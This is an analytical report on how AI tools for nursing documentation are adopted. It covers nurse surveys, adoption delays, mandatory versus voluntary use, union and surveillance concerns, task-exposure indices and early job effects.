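Light use accounts for most of McKinsey's 77%, and only about 2% of nurses said AI was embedded in everything they do. The surveys may also have attracted different kinds of nurses, and none of these figures is for documentation alone. In the Elsevier survey, 40% used clinical AI tools for documentation, and in Incredible Health's, 37% used AI for documentation and charting. If those percentages refer to nurses who already use AI, about 16% of all nurses use it for records, based on either survey.

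Bedside nurses use AI less than average. Nurse.org found that 15% of intensive care nurses and 8% of those in long-term care had used it in the past month, compared with 55% of nurse educators. McKinsey calls 21% of nurses in physician practices "superusers", but only 5% of those in acute care hospitals. Since all these groups are nurses, the profession's attitude to technology can't explain the gap. The hospital setting and the tools available there probably matter more.

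Trust in accuracy was the leading concern in McKinsey's survey, at 33%. Lack of knowledge, which 36% of nurses had put among their top three concerns in 2024, fell to 22%. Asked what would ease their concerns, 54% of nurses chose evidence that AI improves quality and safety, 54% chose stronger protection of patient data, and 39% chose more training. In the Nurse.org survey, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Using AI may build trust, or nurses who already trust it may be more likely to try it. Given the error rates in published tests, nurses' doubts are reasonable, and a hospital will persuade more doubters with its own audit results than with a course on the benefits of AI.

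### Delays on the way to the ward

A hospital that wants a nursing tool encounters the causes of delay in roughly the following order. Each stage includes some work that protects patients and some that only takes time.

| Stage | Worth the time | Mostly wasted time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A controlled pilot on the hospital's own wards | Waiting for proof without measuring anything |
| Procurement | Testing accuracy, with bedside nurses as judges | Several committees reading the same proposal |
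| Security review | Finding out who can hear, keep and reuse recordings | Each hospital writing its own version of the same questionnaire |
| Integration | Checking that values reach the right row, hour and chart | Waiting for the EHR company to open a connection |
| Training | Practice in speaking findings aloud and checking drafts | General lectures about AI |
| Consent | Giving patients a real chance to refuse | Long forms that few people read |
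| Labor agreements | Settling workloads and the use of monitoring data | Holding up agreed AI terms during a dispute about pay |
| Maintenance | Retesting after an update | Adjusting the tool to needless differences between wards |

Procurement can be slow and still miss the main risk. Ontario gave accuracy only 4% of the points in its procurement scoring. Only 19% of nurses in the Nurse.org survey thought nurses had meaningful input into the choice of tools. Goettl recommends including both a nurse who understands the software and one who does the work. For a charting tool, the second nurse should still work night shifts on a busy ward, because she knows when there is no time to check a draft. Negotiating who pays for errors can add more weeks, but a hospital shouldn't skip those negotiations to meet a launch date.

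A slow security review doesn't stop nurses from using AI. Incredible Health found that 65% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while 34% used health care tools such as Epic's. Some of that use is harmless, such as looking up a word, but a nurse who pastes a patient's history into a personal account to tidy a note may send it to a company that has no privacy agreement with her hospital. Hospitals should therefore publish a short rule about patient information at once and approve at least one general tool early, while the full review of the charting product continues.

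Hospitals have less control over integration than over any other delay, because it requires the EHR company's cooperation. A hospital can still shorten the work by agreeing on one set of flowsheet rows for all its wards before the vendor arrives. This also reduces maintenance, since staff have fewer versions to retest after each update.

Training takes less time than hospitals may fear, at least for physicians. Cleveland Clinic ran online sessions for groups of 50, three times a day. At full attendance, 6,000 clinicians would need:

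6,000 / (50 × 3) = 40 days

Ward nurses can't easily attend training between patients, so a hospital has to pay for their time and find cover. They also have more to learn. *Understanding nurse communication key to effective ambient AI use*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, reports that Mercy's nurses were often uncomfortable describing their work aloud and that Mercy had to train them to do it. Practicing with colleagues is better than learning this in front of a frightened patient. Yet in the Nurse.org survey, 60% of nurses whose workplaces had AI tools said their employer's training was inadequate.

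Getting consent to record takes little time if the explanation is short. Cleveland Clinic accepts verbal consent. On a ward, the nurse also needs an easy way to stop recording when a visitor arrives or the conversation turns private.

### Should nurses have to use the tool?

Bon Secours Mercy Health required nurses to use ambient documentation in every patient interaction. Weirich and colleagues compare this with virtual nursing, in which nurses work with patients over video. Their hospitals also treat virtual nursing as a standard part of care. According to HealthExec, they report that use of ambient documentation rose and differences between nurses shrank when leaders stated the requirement clearly and supported it with training, coaching and their own presence on the wards.

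Hospitals have practical reasons to require nurses to use the tool. A nurse who tries it once a week is unlikely to get good at it. If only half the nurses on a ward use it, the hospital has to support two ways of charting. Experience with physicians suggests that when a tool is optional, many people adopt it but often use it only lightly.

Advocate Health gave nurses more control over its ambient AI tool. AONL's *Advocate Health offers tips to make nurses want to use ambient AI* reports that nurses decided when to switch it on, how to describe care without disrupting it, and how data should enter the EHR. Breece, who works for Advocate, and Goettl recommend this approach and advise hospitals to start in simulation. Mercy's experience with AI care plan notes suggests that adoption can also be fast when nurses are involved. McKinsey reports that frontline nurses led the introduction and that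 adoption reached 85% across the system within 30 days.

None of these accounts compares required and voluntary use on similar wards, and most come from people with a stake in the projects. Voluntary use has a clear advantage during a pilot because it gives managers information about the tool. If nurses stop using the tool for drains but keep using it for safety rounds, it probably handles drains badly. If use is required, they may keep using it for drains and quietly retype the entries. Managers who see low use as a failure of leadership, as Weirich and colleagues do, may respond to a bad product with more coaching.

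Hospitals are right to require barcode scanning, because the evidence that it makes care safer is much better than the evidence for any nursing documentation tool. Requiring a documentation tool is also different because nurses have to sign text they didn't write.

Using the tool should therefore be voluntary until the hospital's own audit shows that signed records are at least as accurate as before and that nurses still save time once checking is counted. The hospital can then make the tool the normal method for the tasks that passed, such as intake and output. Nurses should still be able to type when a patient refuses recording, the room is too loud or they have no time to check a draft, so the hospital should not require the tool for every interaction.

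### What nurses' unions object to

National Nurses United (NNU) wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of buying technology that is supposed to make their work easier. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Mills Rodrigo describes the union as more critical of AI than other American unions and among the first to speak out. NNU campaigns for a federal limit on the number of patients per nurse and cites research linking lower patient loads to fewer deaths. Wells and Park support part of this argument by rejecting a claim vendors often use to justify AI, that the country lacks nurses.

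The choice between software and staff depends partly on price. At the assumed $100 a month, licenses for 100 nurses cost $120,000 a year, which would also buy about 2,000 hours of nursing at $60 an hour. If each nurse works 156 shifts a year, the tool has to save this much per shift to match those hours:

2,000 × 60 / (100 × 156) ≈ 7.7 minutes

If the tool saved the 20.6 minutes Bon Secours reports, it would provide more time than the extra staff. If it cost $300 a month, it would have to save 23 minutes to match the extra staff, so it would provide less. But the hours aren't equivalent, because a nurse who works an additional shift can take patients of her own. The union is right that hiring should come first on a ward where nurses have too many patients, though a cheap and accurate tool could still be a good purchase on a well-staffed one.

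Another objection is that employers don't put patients first. In a 2024 NNU survey, 60% of nurses said they didn't trust their employer to treat patient safety as the most important factor when introducing AI, according to Advisory Board (2024). Where software predicted patients' outcomes and needs, 40% said they couldn't change its scores to reflect their own judgment. NNU is a union that campaigns on the issue, so it is not a neutral pollster. The complaint about scores applies less to documentation because a nurse can correct a draft, but it would apply fully if a hospital let a charting tool choose clinical scores and discouraged nurses from changing them.

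Nurses also worry about surveillance. *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse* (Johnson, 2026) reports complaints from Kaiser Permanente nurses who answer advice and triage calls. A charting tool could bring similar monitoring to the ward, since its logs may show when a nurse spoke, how long she stayed with a patient and how quickly she signed the draft. A hospital needs some of this information to find errors, but it should agree in writing not to use the logs to rank nurses by speed, because a nurse who knows her manager is timing her will check her drafts less carefully.

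Employers reply that workers already have a say. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and tool design. The most detailed example is an agreement between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 nurses and other employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, report that the talks took more than 150 hours. The two sides disagreed most about timing. The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers defined a problem. Managers doubted that this was feasible, citing confidentiality and the fact that many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions.

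*AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, creates a task force of five union and five management members. Kaiser must also tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers are to suggest uses for technology.

The agreement gives workers information and a place to raise concerns, but little power to stop a tool, because the task force can make recommendations but has no veto. The task force handles projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, though its members can agree to review other large ones. A charting tool that one region introduces could therefore bypass it, leaving nurses to rely on local bargaining.

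Kochan and colleagues argue that involving workers early prevents delays, because workers spot design flaws before a tool reaches them. This is plausible, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* adds that workers were more receptive when union representatives they knew reassured them. But the report covers the negotiations and has no results from tools yet. Kochan also presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so he is partly assessing his own idea.

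The deal shows how labor agreements can cause both kinds of delay. The 150 hours went into questions that any hospital has to settle. The two sides finished the AI text in August 2025, but the deadline for the task force was 120 days after ratification. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that members had ratified the wider contracts, after two work stoppages, one of them a five-week strike. Other employers could put AI terms into a separate agreement that takes effect immediately.

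In November 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). More hospitals will probably face similar limits. A hospital that plans to buy a charting tool should talk to the nurses' representatives before it chooses a vendor, while it can still write their conditions into the purchase contract.

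## Whether record-keeping is automated before other nursing work

Hospitals began using software to plan staffing and warn about deteriorating patients several years before they adopted tools that draft the chart. Record-keeping is now among nurses' most common uses of AI, roughly level with patient education and looking things up.

### Three degrees of absorption

AI can absorb a task, meaning that it takes over some or all of the work, to three degrees:

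- **AI assists.** A nurse does the task, and software supplies information or a suggestion.
- **AI drafts.** Software produces the work, and a nurse checks and signs it.
- **No nurse.** Software finishes the task, and no nurse checks the individual case.

The table shows the furthest degree that each kind of work seems to have reached by late 2026, at least in some places.

| Work | Furthest degree | What happens |
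|---|---|---|
| Flowsheet entries, handoffs and notes | AI drafts | A nurse corrects the draft and signs it |
| Disease reports | No nurse | Software finds a reportable code and sends the report |
| Reviews for insurers | No nurse, at one hospital | Software handles the paperwork showing that care was necessary |
| Scheduling | No nurse | Software decides who works which shift |
| Monitoring and alerts | AI assists | Software raises an alarm, and a nurse goes to look |
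| Triage | AI assists | Software suggests how urgent a case is, and a nurse decides |
| Patient education | AI drafts | A nurse checks a leaflet before the patient gets it |
| Phone calls | No nurse, for some routine calls | A voice agent calls the patient and refers problems to a nurse |
| Physical care | None | Nurses and assistants do the work |

Disease reports and many schedules don't need an LLM.

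Record-keeping tasks span all three degrees of automation. Software can send a report without a nurse when the facts already exist as codes, but it can only assist with a nursing home assessment that requires someone to examine the resident. Most charting falls between the two. Charting can also become more automated than anyone intended when a nurse signs a batch of entries without reading them, which leaves the task to the software even though her name is on the record.

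### How exposure studies score a nurse's task

Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could make it much faster. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, and a task can be exposed even if no hospital uses AI for it yet. Most studies of exposure use O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation.

The newest index comes from three researchers at MIT. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Each model split a task into two to five parts, identified the part that takes up most of the worker's time, and scored the whole task accordingly:

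- 1 if a general AI agent could at least halve the time without lowering quality
- ½ if that would take extra software, access to internal systems or the ability to interpret images
- 0 if AI could not halve the time

An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task:

exposure = Σ (share of time spent on the task × score of the task)

Documenting patients' medical histories and assessment findings, a task for critical care nurses, received an average score of 0.36 across seven models. The score fell to 0.20 when the researchers weighted the models to fit data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In 2023, GPT-4 had given the same task the full score of 1. The low scores are odd because, according to the usage data, people do use Claude for this task.

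The rule about the slowest part probably explains much of this. Suppose a nurse spends 14 minutes examining a patient and 6 minutes writing up the findings. If AI cuts the writing to 1 minute, the total falls from 20 minutes to 15, a cut of far less than half, so the task scores 0. If O\*NET listed the writing as a separate task, it would score 1. One of the seven models did rate a pest control worker's task of recording the work done as fully exposed, with a note that the task has no physical part.

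The requirement to halve the time is also strict. The voice app in the German nursing homes would score 0 because it cut documentation time by only 28%, even though it is one of the best-documented successes in nursing.

A charting tool has to write to the EHR, so these rules give it at most ½, even though hospitals can already buy one. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their results with other values in place of ½. In the version fitted to Claude use, 8.6 million American workers were in occupations with exposure above 0.5 when tasks that depend on extra software or vision counted for nothing. The number rose to 45 million when those tasks counted in full. The researchers conclude that the right value cannot be determined from data.

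Talking to patients scores low on the new index. GPT-4 had rated a phlebotomist's explanation of a blood draw as fully exposed, but the new index gives it 0 because someone has to be there in person. This is consistent with surveys in which many nurses report using AI for patient education, since writing a leaflet is a different task from explaining it to a patient face to face.

The index has other weaknesses. The models were fairly small, they judged tasks from short descriptions, and no nurses checked the scores.

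Usage data avoid the guesswork but have their own gaps. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the tasks people do with Claude. A task counts if it was feasible according to the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does the whole task and half weight if Claude only helps. By this measure, AI covers 67% of the work of data entry keyers, who read documents and type what they contain.

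A nurse does similar work when she copies readings from a screen, but much of the chart has no source to copy from until she has examined the patient. Claude's usage data also omit a lot of hospital software. Microsoft built its charting research system on OpenAI's models, for instance, so a nurse who used it would not appear in the data. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can also hold back use. It gives the example of authorizing drug refills, which AI could speed up but which the company had not seen Claude do.

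An earlier Anthropic report, published in January, also accounted for how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. Data entry keyers were highly exposed by that measure too.

An occupation's average exposure to AI is a poor guide to which of its tasks will be automated first. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe, an average exposure of 0.481 across 27 tasks. Radiologists and supervisors of office staff both score 0.483. These three jobs have little in common, and AI will not change their tasks in the same order.

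A more useful test would give nurses and AI the same work and compare the results. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, GDPval, compares AI with human professionals in 44 occupations, including registered nursing. But its tasks end in a document or another file, so it tests only nurses' desk work.

### What nurses say they use AI for

Two surveys from 2026 asked about specific tasks. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* gives more detail from the survey of American nurses mentioned earlier, and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* compares nurses with doctors. A dash means the survey gives no figure.

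| Use of AI | Incredible Health: nurses who use AI | Wolters Kluwer: nurses | Wolters Kluwer: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting records | 37% | 29% | 44% |
| Patient education materials | 37% | 41% | 36% |
| Checking drugs or clinical references | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| Summarizing literature or analyzing data | – | 43% | 54% |
| Drafting messages | 27% | – | 34% |
| Talking with patients who don't speak English | – | 32% | – |
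| Clinical decision support | 13% | – | – |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, the doctors' figure for records covers AI scribes, while the nurses' figure covers handoffs, discharge summaries and notes. The companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference tools, so its customers may be more likely than other clinicians to use AI to look things up.

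Even so, record-keeping isn't clearly ahead for nurses in either survey. Charting ties with patient education in one and ranks well below it in the other. A likely reason is that any chatbot can write a plain-language page about wound care, but it would need a connection to the EHR to fill in flowsheet rows.

The figure of 37% for charting also includes much more than the tools that listen and fill in flowsheets. Only 8% of the AI users in Incredible Health's survey used ambient documentation. Since 44% of the nurses surveyed used AI at all, the share of all nurses is:

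0.44 × 0.08 ≈ 3.5%

Most of the others who use AI for charting are probably rewording notes with a general chatbot or using features built into the EHR.

In 2025, 46% of nurses and 38% of doctors used AI at work at least weekly, according to Wolters Kluwer. By 2026, doctors had overtaken nurses, at 74% compared with 70%. This change is consistent with the rapid spread of AI scribes, but the survey can't show that scribes caused it.

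Incredible Health asked nurses where AI's greatest opportunity lay in their specialty, and 36% chose reducing documentation. The same share saw no meaningful opportunity. Half of the nurses who used AI said their last use had saved little or no time, so some of those who saw no opportunity may be basing that view on their own experience.

In interviews for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, nurses considered AI suitable for low-risk, standardized, text-based tasks. One listed checking side effects, interpreting laboratory results and drafting handover notes, and said that AI had no role in hands-on procedures. Another interview study, *Perspectives on AI-Driven Nursing Science Among Nursing Professionals from China*, describes records as the entry point for AI in nursing, because there are so many of them and LLMs write well. It also describes a need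 to automate dangerous or physically exhausting work. So far, automation has mainly helped with typing, though nurses may want help with lifting patients just as much.

### Staffing software and alerts came earlier

Womack (2018), in *Recognition of Hospital Work System Strain*, reports that hospitals were already using software to plan staffing and to rate how much care each patient needed. Hospitals were also running Epic's sepsis prediction model by then. The Taipei hospitals introduced their AI handoffs in 2024, and Microsoft's charting tool for nurses dates from December 2025. Ambience Healthcare, another seller of AI scribes, introduced a nursing summary and an ambient flowsheet tool in June 2026, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*. Staffing software and alerts therefore preceded AI that drafts nursing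 records by at least six years.

The gap depends on what counts as AI. Nurses have used the Braden scale, which adds up points to estimate the risk of pressure injuries, since the 1980s. Wells and Park leave such scales out of their inventory of AI in nursing because experts set the points in advance, rather than a model learning them from data. By the same standard, barcode scanners and monitors that send readings to the EHR are not AI. If they counted, the automation of records would also go back well before 2018.

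Wells and Park compiled their inventory from focus groups with nurses, news and industry sources, and a workshop. They illustrate it with an invented night shift, based on real nurses' experiences, in which one nurse deals with at least eight kinds of AI. A scheduling system has put her on a shift she asked not to work. A virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, interrupts her with an alert and sends her to a patient who might fall. She checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors. Another patient throws a shoe at the on-screen program that is supposed to explain his discharge.

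This composite nurse can suggest corrections to the summaries, but she can't find anyone with the power to override the schedule. Her case shows how much a nurse's control varies between tools, though not how common any of this is. Only one of the three products Wells and Park examine in depth, Epic's charting tools, deals with records. The others are Timpani, which schedules nurses, and Oxevision, which monitors patients in their rooms with a camera.

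Software also manages nurses in ways that have little to do with patients. In April 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute criticized the AI-driven pricing and performance surveillance in apps that hospitals and nursing homes use to fill single shifts. In a survey of hospital nursing professionals, 65% reported behavioral tracking (Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). Wells told Tech Policy Press that scheduling algorithms, productivity tools and app-based work show how hospitals will adopt AI more broadly (Rodrigo and Hendrix (2026), in *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing*). If she is right, nurses should examine who can overrule a charting tool as closely as they examine its accuracy.

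### Where hospitals have cut jobs

In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 utilization review nurses, who read patients' records and show insurers that the care was necessary. The New York State Nurses Association says software from Datavant replaced them, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. The union says the layoffs break a contract with safeguards against AI that nurses won in a 41-day strike earlier that year.

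If the union's account is right, this is the clearest case so far of AI taking over a nursing job completely, and the job was largely working with records. But these nurses read charts that other nurses and physicians had written, so the software could start from finished text. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, said the role also involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning. If so, those discussions have either passed to other Montefiore staff or stopped.

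In a second case, Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and call a nurse if something looks wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reports that the new technology will send data directly to caregivers. The technicians are not nurses, but the change could give nurses more work. A technician can see that a patient has only knocked a wire loose and decide not to call. If the software is worse at recognizing this, nurses will respond to more false alarms.

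### Ability, permission and money

LLMs' strength with text can't fully explain why record-keeping is automated before other nursing work, because AI also does well on much harder problems than charting. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system scored highly on simulated cases, which it worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. If ability alone decided the order, nurses would probably use AI more for clinical decisions than for charting, but in Incredible Health's survey, nearly three times as many use it for charting.

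Limits on what software may do without a nurse explain part of the difference. HIT Consultant reports that the American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions. Having software draft records for nurses to sign fits this demand easily, because a nurse can correct a record before it takes effect. A wrong triage decision, by contrast, can send a patient back to the waiting room within a minute. The software that operates most independently of nurses mostly does work that hospitals don't treat as a care decision, such as schedules, disease reports and insurance paperwork. That gives a hospital a reason to call a program "nonclinical", as Montefiore did.

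However, the simulation also left out the work of observing the patient. Microsoft's system received its findings by asking questions, but on a ward, someone has to notice that the patient is gray and sweating before anyone thinks to ask. Even a hospital that gave AI full authority over triage would still need a person in the room, or much better sensors.

Money points the same way as permission. At the labor cost of $60 an hour assumed earlier, 12 full-time nurses cost:

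12 × 2,080 hours × $60 ≈ $1.5 million a year

A charting tool that saves $98 a month in overtime per nurse would have to be used by about 1,270 nurses to save as much, not counting the price of the software. Utilization review is a full desk job, so a hospital that automates it can cut the salary. Charting is spread over thousands of short moments in other people's jobs, and saving some of that time rarely removes a salary. A hospital that wants to cut costs will therefore look first at nurses who work with records all day, even though bedside nurses complain more about charting.

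Physical care has to wait for better robots. In late 2026, humanoid robots can handle car parts in factory trials, but patients are much harder to handle. Even a robot that succeeded 96% of the time would be far too unreliable for care. Nurses often turn a bedridden patient every two hours, or 12 times a day. If a robot managed each turn with 96% reliability, and failures were independent, the chance of a day without a failure would be:

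0.96¹² ≈ 61%

*Opportunities, Challenges, and Future Directions for the Integration of Automation* lists mobility support among five kinds of nursing work that are highly suitable for automation, along with documentation, medication, monitoring and infection control. For mobility support, that looks premature, because moving a patient is harder and riskier than moving a car part. Patients weigh more than most parts, move unexpectedly and have tubes attached. A patient who falls may break a hip, while a dropped part costs a few dollars.

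### Is charting part of thinking?

Some nurses object that charting is more than clerical work, because writing something down makes them think about it. A nurse who types urine outputs of 60, 40 and 25 mL in successive hours may realize that the patient's kidneys are in trouble. She may go back to check the patient again when she has to choose between "drowsy" and "confused". If software makes the entries, she could understand the patient less well even though the record is complete. An accuracy audit would not reveal this, because every entry could be correct.

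The argument that charting helps nurses think is a serious one, but it applies to only part of the chart. A nurse learns nothing by entering the same skin finding in a second place. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* calls duplicate charting the clearest near-term target for AI, and nurse managers in the report also complained about repeated flowsheet fields and separate risk screens. Charting done at the end of a busy shift also comes too late to inform most of a nurse's decisions.

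Documentation tools differ in how much of the nurse's thinking they replace. A nurse who dictates still has to decide what she saw and put it into words, so she does most of the thinking but no longer has to search for the right row. Ambient documentation replaces more, because software decides which parts of a conversation belong in the record. Software that writes a summary from the chart can replace the most, since the nurse may never go back over the shift herself.

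Hospitals can keep the useful part of manual charting and automate the rest. Nurses should state scores, goals and causes themselves before the software suggests any. Black Book advises hospitals to prohibit software from silently filling in fields where an error carries high liability, which would help for the same reason. When a nurse confirms a urine output, the screen can show the last few values beside it, so that she sees the trend she might have noticed while typing.

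Nobody seems to have tested whether nurses who use these tools know their patients less well. A hospital could test this cheaply during a pilot by asking nurses with and without the tool, at the end of a shift, to describe how each patient had changed and what worried them, without opening the chart. A second person could then compare the answers with the record. If nurses with the tool did clearly worse, the hospital would have found a drawback that time studies don't measure.

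### Is there any effect on nursing jobs?

There is no sign yet that AI has reduced the number of nurses. Wells and Park note that health care is the leading driver of US job growth, and that health care and social assistance account for nearly 15% of employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of registered nurses to grow about 5% from 2024 to 2034. The 12 jobs at Montefiore are a tiny share of the more than three million nursing jobs in the country.

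The measured time savings are also too small to reverse that growth. Suppose hospitals could turn every minute saved at Bon Secours Mercy Health, 2.9% of a shift, into fewer nurses, and did so for the whole profession:

1.05 × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 1.02

The country would still have 2% more nurses in 2034 than in 2024. The actual effect on staffing would be smaller, because minutes saved here and there rarely add up to a whole position.

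Outside the United States, AI is more likely to ease a nursing shortage than to cause layoffs. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world was short 5.8 million nurses and midwives in 2023 and will still be short 4.1 million in 2030. Wells and Park deny that the United States has such a shortage, but wards can employ too few nurses even in a country with enough licensed ones.

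Studies of the whole labor market would probably miss an early effect on nursing. Anthropic compared workers in the occupations with the most Claude use to workers in occupations with almost none, and found no clear difference in unemployment, using a method that could detect a gap of about one percentage point. It also found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in the most exposed occupations, but this result was barely statistically significant. The analysis came out in March 2026, before most hospitals could have had an AI charting tool for nurses, so it can't show what those tools will do.

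Growing demand for care can also hide job losses. If a hospital hires 50 ward nurses and cuts 12 reviewers, its headcount rises by 38. Researchers looking for an effect of automation should therefore separately count jobs that consist mostly of record-keeping, such as utilization review, chart abstraction and assessment coordination in nursing homes. They should also track vacancies that employers stop advertising, because a hospital can shrink a department without laying anyone off.
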